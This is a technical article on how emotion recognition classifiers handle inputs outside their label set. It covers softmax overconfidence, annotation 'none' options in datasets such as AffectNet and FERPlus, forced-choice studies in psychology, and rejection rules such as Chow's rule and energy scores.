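# Open-Set Recognition and Abstention in Emotion Recognition Systems

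## Emotion classifiers and the inputs their labels do not cover

An emotion recognition system is a program that takes a picture of a face, a recording of a voice or a piece of text and returns the name of an emotion. Developers have built them for driver monitoring, health care, education, security and human resources. These systems usually use classification. The program trains on many examples, each with a label from a short list, and then assigns labels from that list to new inputs. For faces, the list usually has seven labels: surprise, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness, anger and neutral.

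People's faces also express contempt, boredom and embarrassment, which are not among the seven labels. A program with only those labels will still assign one of them to a contemptuous face unless its developers have given it another way to respond, such as reporting that the face matches none of its classes or withholding an answer because the case is doubtful.

The contemptuous face makes a convenient test case because the data for it exist. AffectNet, a large collection of labelled face photographs, has contempt as an eighth category, so researchers can train a classifier on the other seven and then show it the contempt pictures. (A contemptuous face, in this sense, is one that annotators labelled contempt. What the person in the photograph felt is another matter.)

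### From a photograph to a label

*Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) divides a neural classifier into a feature extractor and a classifier proper. The feature extractor turns the input into a long list of numbers, called features. The input can be the pixels of a face, the sound wave of a speech clip or a chart of its frequencies over time, or the words or word fragments of a text. Training adjusts the extractor so that inputs with the same label get features that the classifier proper can easily group together.

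From there on, the process is much the same for a face, a voice or a sentence. The second part has a set of weights for each class. It multiplies the features by those weights and adds up the results to get one number per class, called a logit. A logit can be any size, positive or negative. A high logit for happiness means that the features fit what the classifier learned from happy faces.

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For an input $x$ and a list of $K$ classes, where $z_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$:

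$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the contemptuous face gets a logit of 3 for happiness (because the mouth is pulled up at one corner), 2 for neutral, 1 for disgust and 0 for each of the other four emotions. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and four times 1, which add up to 34.2. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.59 for happiness, 0.22 for neutral, 0.08 for disgust and 0.03 for each of the rest, so the program returns "happiness".

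This calculation cannot assign any probability to contempt. The seven probabilities must add up to one, so the largest is always at least one seventh, and some label always ranks first. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. If all seven logits dropped by 10, the face would fit every class far worse, but the probabilities would not change. The 0.59 is the probability of happiness assuming that the answer is one of the seven, and the formula provides no way to check that assumption. A program built this way is a closed-set classifier. The emotions in its training data are its known classes, and contempt, which appears only in use, is an unknown class.

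A classifier can give its top label a high probability even when the input belongs to none of its classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean top probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored higher, so a probability cut-off could help separate them from noise.

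Softmax scores barely separate known from unknown facial expressions. In *Open-Set Facial Expression Recognition*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on AffectNet's seven basic classes and tested whether its softmax score could pick out pictures of contempt. The AUROC was 0.552, so the score rated a random contempt picture as less familiar than a random picture from a known class about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. AffectNet's noisy labels and the classifier's accuracy of only about 60% on known faces probably don't explain this result, because the score did no better on RAF-DB, a cleaner dataset where accuracy is around 90%. It averaged 0.497 there when the researchers held out each of the seven basic classes in turn.

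The forced label also doesn't reliably indicate what the face does show. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on everyday objects, but never on cats, labeled almost every cat a dog, which at least identified a similar animal. But when surprise was the unknown class in a face classifier, the surprised faces were spread across all six remaining labels, most often happiness. A label of "happiness" on a contemptuous face therefore need not mean that the face looks close to happy.

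### Three kinds of misfit

The photograph of the contemptuous face is good and the expression is readable, but the classifier's list of labels does not include contempt. The classifier should therefore reject the image by outputting "none of the known classes". The image is still worth keeping, because rejected inputs can be used to extend the list. Zhu and colleagues describe rejection as the first step of a longer cycle in which a system collects the inputs it has rejected, groups the similar ones and eventually learns them as new classes. If contemptuous faces keep arriving, the developer can see that contempt should be added. Whether an emotion is unknown depends on the list, so an eight-class classifier trained on all of AffectNet would not need to reject this image, since contempt is one of its labels.

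Other inputs combine listed emotions or are ambiguous between them. A compound expression such as happy surprise combines two basic ones, and viewers may agree on what they see. Viewers disagree about an ambiguous input, with, say, five votes for sadness and five for neutral. "None of the known classes" would be a poor answer in either case, because the listed emotions do describe the face, though it takes two labels rather than one. Zhang and colleagues tested compound expressions as if they were an unknown class, with RAF-DB's basic expressions as the known ones. Their detection method averaged an AUROC of 0.909 with one basic emotion held out, but only 0.771 on compound expressions. They attribute the drop to the basic expressions that a compound contains. That explanation seems right, and it also raises the question of whether a system should reject compound expressions at all.

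Other inputs carry no information about anyone's emotion, such as a photograph without a face, a clip without speech, or a recording too noisy to use. The sensible response is to ask for another recording or check the equipment. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists broken sensors among the causes of unfamiliar inputs. It also describes a separate filter, well suited to these cases, that inspects each input before the classifier runs and passes on only what it accepts. A face detector or a speech detector can serve as this filter, and it does not need to recognize emotions.

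A face can be both ambiguous and partly off the list. For example, viewers of a faint smirk may split between contempt, happiness and neutral. Still, the responses differ enough that a system that treats the cases alike will handle some of them badly. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, make this point about systems with a single score for doubt. The score rises both for faces that people disagree about and for faces unlike the training data, so any cut-off rejects both. With two scores, they kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces while rejecting the same share of inputs unlike the training data. Those inputs were damaged photographs (blurred, noisy or partly covered) and faces from another dataset. None showed an emotion missing from the list, so the tests provide little evidence about contempt.

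### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Researchers have approached these problems under several overlapping names, so the tasks are easier to tell apart by the question each one answers.

| Task | Question | Right answer for the contemptuous face |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Which known emotion is this, if any? | None of the known classes |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Is this input unlike the training data? | Yes in its emotion, no in its camera or lighting |
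| Abstention | Is it safe to give a label? | No label |
| Zero-shot naming | Which of these described classes fits, including classes without training examples? | Contempt, if someone has put it on the list |

An open-set recognition system must reject inputs from unknown classes and still label inputs from known classes correctly. In *Open-Set Video-based Facial Expression Recognition with Human Expression-sensitive Prompting*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) define the task as sorting inputs into $K$ known classes plus one extra class for everything else. Contempt, boredom and embarrassment would all go in that extra class, and the system need not tell them apart.

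Out-of-distribution detection is harder to define, because "unlike the training data" can mean two things. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the style or recording conditions have changed. They find that most work on out-of-distribution detection is about semantic shift, and in that sense it tackles the same problem as open-set recognition. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), keeps the two tasks in the same category.

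An open-set test divides the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown, for example by withholding contempt when training on AffectNet. An out-of-distribution test typically takes its unknown inputs from an unrelated dataset, such as pictures of house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Out-of-distribution tests are generally easier, and a method that detects house numbers may well miss contempt, since a contemptuous face differs from a neutral one by a few small muscle movements.

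The ambiguity affects which inputs a system should reject. A happy face in bad light belongs to a known class and only the conditions are new, so a detector of unknown emotions should accept it, while a detector of anything unfamiliar should reject it. Yang and colleagues expect an ordinary classifier to label inputs correctly when only the conditions change, but they say that in high-risk uses such as medical imaging, it can be reasonable to reject every input that departs from the training data.

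Abstention is the broadest of the four terms, since it covers withholding a label for any reason. Hendrickx and colleagues trace the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. They distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs in a region where the classifier cannot separate the classes reliably, from novelty rejection, for inputs too different from the training examples. A split vote between sadness and neutral would fall under ambiguity, and the contemptuous face under novelty. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, use "reject option" more narrowly. For them, a classifier with a reject option is still built on the assumption that every input belongs to a known class, and it withholds a label only when its confidence is low. The disagreement is only about terms, but it means that what one paper calls "rejection" another may call "abstention". It is clearer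 to use "rejection" only for the claim that no known class fits.

Every form of abstention leaves some inputs unanswered. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which the system answers only if its top probability exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold prevents more errors but leaves more inputs unanswered. A threshold alone doesn't help when the classifier confidently labels an unknown emotion.

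Zero-shot naming goes beyond rejection by trying to identify the new class. Geng and colleagues distinguish it from open-set recognition by the information available. A zero-shot system receives some description of the unseen classes, while an open-set system has no information about them. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "a photo of a happy expression", so a user can add a phrase about contempt without collecting images of contemptuous faces. As Liu and colleagues describe the procedure, however, the match scores usually go through a softmax over the phrases. The system therefore still chooses from a list, although the list is longer and easier to edit. If contempt is not on the list, a contemptuous face will still be assigned the best match among the other phrases.

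### Where a forced label does harm

A wrong "happiness" label does little harm in a photo-sorting app, but in mental health support someone may act, or decide not to act, because of it. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) lists mental health support among the uses where a single emotion word gives a false impression of precision. In the paper's example, annotators had labelled an utterance as anger or frustration, but three models, each using a single kind of signal, all classified it as happiness. A clinician who saw the same label from all three models would probably be reassured.

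Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that when someone feels grief mixed with relief, a classifier assigns a coarse category and the system responds to that category instead of the person's actual state. They do not count the people harmed, but the problem does not depend on a rare malfunction, since a closed-set classifier treats every such person this way. They also note that the European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. Health is therefore one of the settings where these systems may still operate.

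Rejecting unknown emotions would not prevent every harmful label. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026) reports that a pretrained model labelled a post from an online mental health community Neutral, although the post described agoraphobia, the fear of places that are hard to escape. The researchers' relabelling procedure, which selects posts by the model's uncertainty, changed the label to Fear. Because Fear was an available label, a perfect detector of unlisted emotions would have left the post labelled Neutral, but abstaining on doubtful labels might have prevented the error.

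## What people do when no emotion label fits

A classifier with seven emotion labels has to give a contemptuous face one of them, even if contempt isn't on the list. Some of the people who label training data have been able to answer "none", "uncertain", "unknown", "other" or "not a face" instead. In the largest of the face datasets, they did so for almost a third of the pictures. Developers usually delete those answers before training, so the classifier doesn't learn from them.

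### Five datasets and their ways out

In the experiments on unseen expressions described above, Zhang and colleagues used RAF-DB, FERPlus and AffectNet, three collections of face photographs from the internet. Li, Deng and Du (2017, *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*) built RAF-DB from Flickr pictures found with keywords such as "giggle", "rage" and "expressionless". FERPlus, also written FER+, is a relabelled version of an older collection, FER-2013. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016, *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*) paid crowd workers to redo the labels because the originals were only about 65% accurate. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017, *AffectNet*) ran 1,250 emotion-related searches in six languages and hired 12 annotators, whom they trained over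 three sessions.

IEMOCAP and CREMA-D are collections of acted speech. For IEMOCAP, Busso and colleagues (2008) recorded pairs of actors in partly scripted, partly improvised conversations. In CREMA-D, 91 actors speak sentences from a set of 12 in six emotions. *Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Emotion Recognition, from Databases to Models* reports that 2,443 raters gave 223,260 ratings of the CREMA-D clips, or 30 per clip. The ratings cover the sound alone, the picture alone and the two together.

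| Dataset | Size | Emotion labels | People per item | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 29,672 images | Surprise, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness, anger, neutral | About 40 | No option described |
| FERPlus | 35,887 images | The same seven and contempt | 10 | "Unknown", "not a face" |
| AffectNet | About 450,000 labelled images | The same seven and contempt | 1, or 2 for 36,000 images | "None", "uncertain", "non-face" |
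| IEMOCAP | 10,039 speaking turns | The same seven, frustration and excitement | 3 | "Other", with a written comment |
| CREMA-D | 7,442 clips | Anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, neutral | About 9 for sound alone | No option described |

Barsoum and colleagues write that each worker labeling FERPlus had to choose one of eight emotions. But the label files have ten columns of votes, and the notes in *FER+*, a public copy of the project's code repository, list the last two as "unknown" and "NF (Not a Face)". The workers evidently had two other options that the paper doesn't mention. The notes also don't define "unknown", so a vote for it could mean that the emotion was missing from the list or that the worker couldn't tell.

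### What annotators did with the option

AffectNet separates those two meanings. Mollahosseini and colleagues reserved "none" for expressions outside the eight labels, such as sleepy, bored, confused, ashamed and focused faces. Annotators chose "uncertain" when they could not decide. "Non-face" covered pictures without a face, drawings, watermarked faces and faces distorted beyond a natural shape. These options match the three kinds of misfit in the previous section fairly well.

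The annotators marked 35,322 images "none", 13,163 "uncertain" and 88,895 "non-face", together about 30% of all their labels. "None" is more common than any emotion label except happy and neutral, and almost seven times as common as contempt. Although no word on the list suited the "none" faces, the annotators still rated them for valence (how positive or negative) and arousal (how excited or calm).

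The search results also suggest that some expressions fall outside the list. Annotators labelled 2.4% of the pictures returned for contempt-related phrases as contempt and 11.2% as "none". These proportions depend on what people post online and what search engines return, so they would probably differ for images from a driver-monitoring camera or a clinic.

"None" would seem to be exactly the label that a developer needs for training a system to reject unknown emotions. Unfortunately, annotators rarely agreed on it. Mollahosseini and colleagues had a second person label 36,000 images without seeing the first person's answer, and the two agreed on 60.7% of them. The rate varied a great deal by label:

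| Label from one annotator | Share of cases where the other chose the same label |
|---|---|
| Non-face | 83.9% |
| Happy | 79.6% |
| Contempt | 66.9% |
| Neutral | 50.8% |
| Uncertain | 20.6% |
| None | 9.6% |

When one annotator chose "none", the other most often chose neutral (22.6%), anger (16.9%), sad (14.5%) or happy (12.0%). The other annotator also chose "none" 9.6% of the time, which is barely above chance, since "none" makes up about 7.7% of all labels in the dataset. Agreement on "uncertain" was further above chance, because that label makes up only about 3% of the total.

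Mollahosseini and colleagues looked at some of the "none" images and concluded that the emotions in them are very subtle and easy to confuse with others. Annotators may also differ in how loosely they apply a word like "sad", so one may see a face as sad when another sees it as tired. Either way, a single "none" vote is weak evidence that a face shows an emotion missing from the list. Contempt is a better test case for unknown emotions because annotators agree on it about two-thirds of the time.

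One person's choice of a listed emotion can also be unreliable when a face is hard to read. In *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) had 13 people relabel a set of difficult AffectNet pictures, and the labels shifted significantly towards neutral and happy.

IEMOCAP's evaluators could choose "other" when no listed emotion fit, but it won the vote in under 1% of the turns that had a winner. One reason is that Busso and colleagues had already lengthened the list. They designed the recordings around anger, sadness, happiness, frustration and neutral, then added more labels because these did not adequately describe some turns. They say a longer list describes the speech better but lowers agreement. The voting rule also hides some uses of "other", because one evaluator's "other" does not affect the final label when the remaining two agree on a listed emotion.

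### How often people agree

Most speech clips get at least one dissenting label. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Ambiguity in Emotion*, report that all annotators agreed on 16.1% of IEMOCAP's utterances, and that 14.2% had no majority label because the vote was tied. For CREMA-D's audio-only ratings, the figures were 5.1% and 8.7%.

The unanimity figures don't show that CREMA-D is three times as ambiguous as IEMOCAP, because CREMA-D has about nine votes per utterance and IEMOCAP about three, and unanimity gets harder with every extra person. If each listener independently picks the most popular label with a probability of 0.8, three listeners will all pick it about 51% of the time ($0.8^3$) and nine listeners about 13% of the time ($0.8^9$), although the clip is equally clear in both cases.

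The figure for missing majorities also depends on the list of labels. Busso and colleagues found a single winning label in 74.6% of turns, which leaves 25.4% without one, rather than 14.2%. Wu and colleagues used a shorter list of five classes: happy (merged with excited), sad, neutral, angry and "others". In one IEMOCAP conversation, a speaker says "What?" and the three evaluators choose happiness, surprise and excitement. This is a three-way tie on the original list, but happiness wins by two votes to one when excitement is merged with it.

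The "others" class in that shorter list is also narrower than its name suggests, because 92% of it is frustration. A classifier trained on this class learns mostly what frustrated speech sounds like, so it would be unlikely to put an embarrassed or bored voice there.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between people after correcting for chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. IEMOCAP's kappa was 0.27 on the original labels and 0.35 after Busso and colleagues merged happiness with excitement and moved fear, disgust and surprise into "other". Agreement was lower in scripted conversations, where 66.9% of turns had a winning label, than in improvised ones, where 83.1% did. Busso and colleagues attribute this to the scripts' gradual shifts from one emotion to another, since each improvised scene aimed at a particular emotion.

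Labels become more stable as more people vote. Barsoum and colleagues took 10,000 FERPlus images, treated the majority of all ten votes as the correct label, and checked how often a smaller group of those voters would have reached it. Three people matched it 46% of the time, five about 67%, and seven more than 80%. These rates have to rise with group size because the smaller groups are part of the ten. Still, 46% for three people is low, and most AffectNet images were labeled by only one person.

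Agreement among listeners also doesn't establish what the speaker meant to express. Raters who only heard CREMA-D's clips reached a majority label for 91.3% of them, but according to *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, they identified the intended emotion just 41% of the time. With picture and sound together, the figure was 64%. In IEMOCAP, six actors labelled their own improvised turns, and their labels matched the evaluators' majority label 60% of the time on average. Individual evaluators' labels matched it 79% of the time, though this comparison favours them because their votes had produced the majority.

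### What developers remove before training

Researchers discard some of this information from each dataset when they train a classifier. Mollahosseini and colleagues trained their own AffectNet classifier on the eight emotion labels, without "none", "uncertain" or "non-face". *Re-learning of Child Model for Misclassified data by using KL Divergence* (2019) excludes the same three categories because it considers them unrelated to facial emotions. This holds for "non-face" but not for "none", which by definition includes shame and boredom. Zhang and colleagues also describe AffectNet as a dataset of eight expressions, so even their research on unknown emotions did not use the 35,322 faces that people had marked as fitting none of the eight labels.

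With FERPlus, *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) drops every image whose most frequent vote is "unknown" or "not a face". The images that remain can still have some "unknown" votes. Barsoum and colleagues train on the proportions of votes for the eight emotions, which have to add up to one, so "unknown" has no place in them. They also reset stray votes to zero. (The paper applies this to an emotion "tagged less than once", which only makes sense if it means a single vote.)

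Suppose ten people look at a faint smirk, and five choose neutral, one chooses contempt and four choose "unknown". If a developer discards the "unknown" votes and the single vote for contempt, the training label becomes 100% neutral. The classifier is then trained to predict neutral with full confidence, even though half of the people did not choose it.

RAF-DB has no such votes to discard, but Li and colleagues filtered it in two other ways. They began by estimating how reliable each annotator was. In their model, annotator $i$ has a reliability $\alpha_i$, image $j$ has a difficulty $1/\beta_j$, and the probability that the annotator gives the image its correct label is

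$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

Nobody knows the correct labels, so an algorithm starts from the majority vote and alternates between estimating the labels and updating each annotator's estimated reliability. Li and colleagues kept the answers of 285 of their 315 annotators. The method is a sensible defence against people who click at random, but an annotator who sees contempt and has to pick from seven unsuitable labels may well give answers as scattered as a careless annotator's, and the model cannot distinguish the two.

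Li and colleagues then sorted the images by their votes, weighted by reliability. A label counts as valid for an image if its total is above the average for the seven labels. With 40 equally reliable votes, the average is 5.7, so six votes are enough. Images with one valid label form the basic-expression subset, and images with two emotions form the compound subset. They removed faces with a neutral label from the compound subset.

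The basic subset, which Zhang and colleagues used, has 15,339 images, and the compound subset has roughly 4,000. About 10,000 images, a third of the collection, are in neither. A contemptuous face would be among them if 40 annotators split their votes 16, 14 and 10 among neutral, happiness and disgust. We can't tell how many of these images show an unlisted emotion and how many are just hard to read, because the annotators had no way to record the difference.

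Speech emotion researchers usually drop utterances on which annotators' votes are tied. Wu and colleagues note that a classifier trained this way will still be given such utterances in use, and they test several ways of handling them, including training on them.

### Forced choice in the psychology laboratory

Psychologists had argued about the same problem well before these datasets existed. In many studies of facial expression, people look at a photograph and have to pick one emotion from a short list. Researchers have used the high agreement in such studies as evidence that people everywhere recognize certain emotions in the face. That evidence is weaker if having to choose from a list produces some of the agreement.

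When people must choose from a fixed list of emotions, high agreement on a label doesn't prove that they would have chosen it freely. James Russell made this criticism in *Forced-Choice Response Format in the Study of Facial Expression* (1993). He showed people a face that earlier studies had treated as a standard expression of anger, and he varied the list of answers. When the list did not include anger, people could still converge on another label, such as contempt, disgust or frustration, depending on what the list offered.

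Mark Frank and Janat Stennett replied in *The Forced-Choice Paradigm and the Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2001) by adding one option to the forced-choice format, "none of these terms are correct". People still agreed on the expected labels for the standard expressions more often than chance would predict. They no longer agreed on wrong labels, and they chose "none" for an unfamiliar expression that matched no emotion on the list. Adding four more emotion words did not change the overall pattern. Frank and Stennett accepted that the original format could create false agreement, but argued that including a "none" option fixes the problem.

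DiGirolamo and Russell raised a different problem in *The Emotion Seen in a Face Can Be a Methodological Artifact* (2017). They found that people can arrive at the same label by elimination. Given four faces and four labels, someone who recognizes happiness, sadness and anger in three of the faces may give the fourth face the remaining label, whatever it looks like. If everyone does this, they will agree perfectly on the fourth face even though its expression played no part in their choice.

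The criticism and the reply are compatible. Frank and Stennett showed that agreement on the standard expressions does not depend entirely on the lack of a "none" option, and DiGirolamo and Russell showed that people can still agree on a label for reasons other than the face itself. A "none" option probably makes people less likely to choose a label by elimination, but they can still prefer the leftover label to "none".

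Russell's original criticism seems to matter more for the datasets than elimination does. Annotators go through hundreds or thousands of pictures in which any label can come up again, so they have less reason to think that one of them is "left over". But they must still choose from a list, and the RAF-DB list includes neither contempt nor a "none of these" option. If most annotators label a contemptuous face as happy, their agreement could be the kind that Russell produced by removing anger from the options.

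"None" worked as a reply in Frank and Stennett's experiments, where the faces that did fit a label were clear examples of their emotions. It was unreliable for the ordinary photographs in AffectNet, where two trained annotators almost never agreed on it.

### What the labels can teach a model

In training, a classifier compares its own probabilities with the labels. Barsoum and colleagues' most direct method, called cross-entropy, computes the following loss for each image, where $p_k$ is the share of votes for emotion $k$ and $q_k$ is the classifier's probability for it:

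$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} p_k \log q_k$$

The loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the votes, so an even split between sadness and neutral trains the classifier to give each about 0.5. This is useful because it records people's doubt. But the loss has no term for "none of these", and images or "unknown" votes that developers have discarded don't affect it. A model therefore can't learn when to decline from labels if people had no "none of these" option or if developers removed those answers.

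Vote splits cannot replace a "none" option. If annotators have only seven labels and contempt is not one of them, their votes can split the same way for a face that shows contempt as for a face halfway between happiness and neutral. Those votes do not train a classifier to distinguish the two faces.

Restoring AffectNet's deleted "none" images as a ninth class would not solve the problem, because a second annotator confirmed that label less than 10% of the time. A rare class can also fail for lack of examples. Barsoum and colleagues included contempt in their list, but their best classifier recognized only about 4% of the contemptuous faces and called 54% of them neutral, which they attributed to the small number of training examples.

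Better labels would need several annotators per item, separate options for "not on the list" and "can't tell", and a record of every vote. AffectNet has the separate options but usually only one annotator, while FERPlus has ten votes per item but a single undefined "unknown" option. IEMOCAP has three evaluators and written comments, which could show what people meant by "other". Until such labels exist on a large scale, most developers have to train on the known emotions alone, and they usually decide whether to reject an input using a score they compute after training.

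## How a system scores an input and decides to reject it

A system that can decline to answer needs a score for how well an input fits the known classes and a threshold to compare it with. Let $s(x)$ be the score of input $x$, with higher values for more familiar-looking inputs (some papers reverse the sign). If $\hat{c}(x)$ is the classifier's top class and $\tau$ the threshold, the output is

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \hat{c}(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{no known label} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

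*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin et al., 2026) describes open-set systems in this form. With most scores, the label still comes from the largest logit, as in a closed-set classifier, and the score only determines whether the system returns it. A developer can therefore easily add a score to a classifier someone else has trained. But if the feature extractor produces the same features for contemptuous and happy faces, no score computed from those features can separate them.

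### When it pays to withhold a label

Chow's rule sets the threshold by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of giving no answer. In the version that Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs $c$, a number between 0 and 0.5. If the top class has probability $p$ of being right, giving that label costs $1-p$ on average. The system should therefore abstain when

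$$\max_k p(k \mid x) \le 1 - c$$

Suppose a clinic decides that leaving a face unlabeled is 0.3 times as bad as labeling it wrongly, because a nurse then has to look at the recording. The threshold is then 0.7, so the contemptuous face from the earlier example gets no label, because its top probability is 0.59, for happiness. If abstaining were 0.45 times as bad as a wrong label, the threshold would be 0.55 and the program would return "happiness".

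The rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule only requires each probability to fall on the correct side of the threshold. With $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Overconfident networks put probabilities on the wrong side when they assign 0.95 to labels that are right only 70% of the time.

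Developers often can't put a price on abstaining, so they look at what a system achieves at each threshold instead. A selective classifier is a classifier combined with a rule $g$, where $g(x)$ is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, defines its coverage and selective risk as

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\ell(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

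where $\ell(x)$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. A system that answers for 800 of 1,000 faces and gets 80 of them wrong has a coverage of 0.8 and a selective risk of 0.1.

A higher threshold reduces risk only if the wrong answers tend to have the lowest scores, so the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. Developers sometimes calibrate a classifier, which means adjusting its probabilities until labels with a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Rabanser shows that calibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot correct a bad ordering, because the system would still reject the same inputs first.

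### Why correct probabilities can miss an unknown class

Chow's rule uses probabilities over the known classes only. Let $q(k \mid x)$ be the true probability of emotion $k$ when every emotion is possible, and $u(x)$ the true probability that the emotion is not on the list. A perfect classifier trained on the known classes would learn

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{q(k \mid x)}{1 - u(x)}$$

A classifier could give every face in two groups a probability of 0.71 for happiness. In one group, 1% of the faces show contempt, which is not one of the known classes, so "happiness" is right about 70% of the time. In the other, 90% show contempt, and "happiness" is right only 7% of the time. The classifier has made no error about the known classes in either group, and with an abstention cost of 0.3, Chow's rule accepts both.

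*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that a threshold on the top known-class probability can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. In the paper's example, all known classes are equally likely. With seven emotions, the top probability is then one seventh whether the chance of an unknown emotion is 1% or 99%, so no threshold can distinguish the two cases.

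They also derive the best possible rule, which is to reject when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\left(1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

Roughly, $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for rejecting a known input and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting an unknown one. The first term accounts for uncertainty between known classes, as in Chow's rule. The second compares how common such an input is among unknown inputs, $P_{\text{out}}(x)$, with how common it is among known ones, $P_{\text{in}}(x)$.

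Developers usually have no examples from which to estimate $P_{\text{out}}$, so practical scores rely on an assumption about unknown inputs, for example that they produce weak logits or lie far from the training data. Contempt may not fit either assumption.

### Open space

The same problem has a geometric form. An input's features place it at a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the training examples fill only part of that space. The region far from all of them is called open space. As Geng and colleagues explain, open space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies there:

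$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $O$ is open space, $S$ is the whole space under consideration, and $f(x)$ is 1 where the system assigns a known label and 0 where it rejects. Open-set recognition means finding the $f$ that minimises $R_O(f) + \lambda R_\varepsilon(f)$, where $R_\varepsilon$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the second term, a system could avoid open space risk entirely by accepting almost nothing. The formula is more a guide than something to calculate, because nobody knows exactly where open space begins for photographs of faces.

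Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, argue that classifiers with a confidence threshold, including Chow's, still accept an unlimited amount of open space. Such a classifier is least confident near the boundary between two classes and becomes more confident farther from it, even where there are no training examples.

Logits are weighted sums of the features, so tripling every feature triples every logit (ignoring constant terms). Tripling logits of (2, 0, 0, 0) to (6, 0, 0, 0) raises the top probability from 0.71 to 0.99, so the classifier is more confident about the second input even though it may be far outside the training data.

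In a toy experiment in *Deep Gamblers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to separate two overlapping clouds of points, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then added a third cloud around (5, −5) at test time. Their baseline rejected points by entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. It rejected the third cloud only after rejecting most of the other points. A network with an extra output trained for abstention rejected the third cloud much earlier.

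Geng and colleagues also describe a measure called openness, which compares the number of classes in training and testing:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{train}} + N_{\text{test}}}}$$

Training a classifier on AffectNet's seven basic classes and testing it on those plus contempt gives an openness of only about 0.03, where 0 means a fully closed problem. But the softmax score was barely better than chance at detecting contempt in this setting. Openness is based on the number of unknown classes and doesn't measure how closely they resemble the known ones.

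### Scores from the logits

The simplest scores use the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ that the classifier has already computed:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = \max_k p(k \mid x), \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The third is called the energy score, or log-sum-exp. (Energy itself usually has the opposite sign, so low energy means a familiar input.) Two invented inputs to a four-class classifier show how the scores differ:

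| Score | Logits (2, 0, 0, 0) | Logits (10, 8, 8, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| Maximum logit | 2 | 10 |
| Energy score | 2.34 | 10.34 |

In both cases the top logit is 2 higher than the others, so softmax gives the same probabilities. With an abstention cost of 0.3, Chow's threshold is 0.7 and the system accepts both inputs. An energy threshold of 5 would reject the first and accept the second.

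Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how the three scores are related:

$$\log s_{\text{softmax}} = s_{\text{logit}} - s_{\text{energy}}$$

The overall strength of the logits therefore cancels out in the softmax score. This loses useful information if unknown inputs tend to produce weaker responses, and van den Bergh and colleagues report that the features of unknown inputs are usually smaller. But an unfamiliar face can produce strong logits, for example if it has the raised mouth corners that the classifier associates with happiness.

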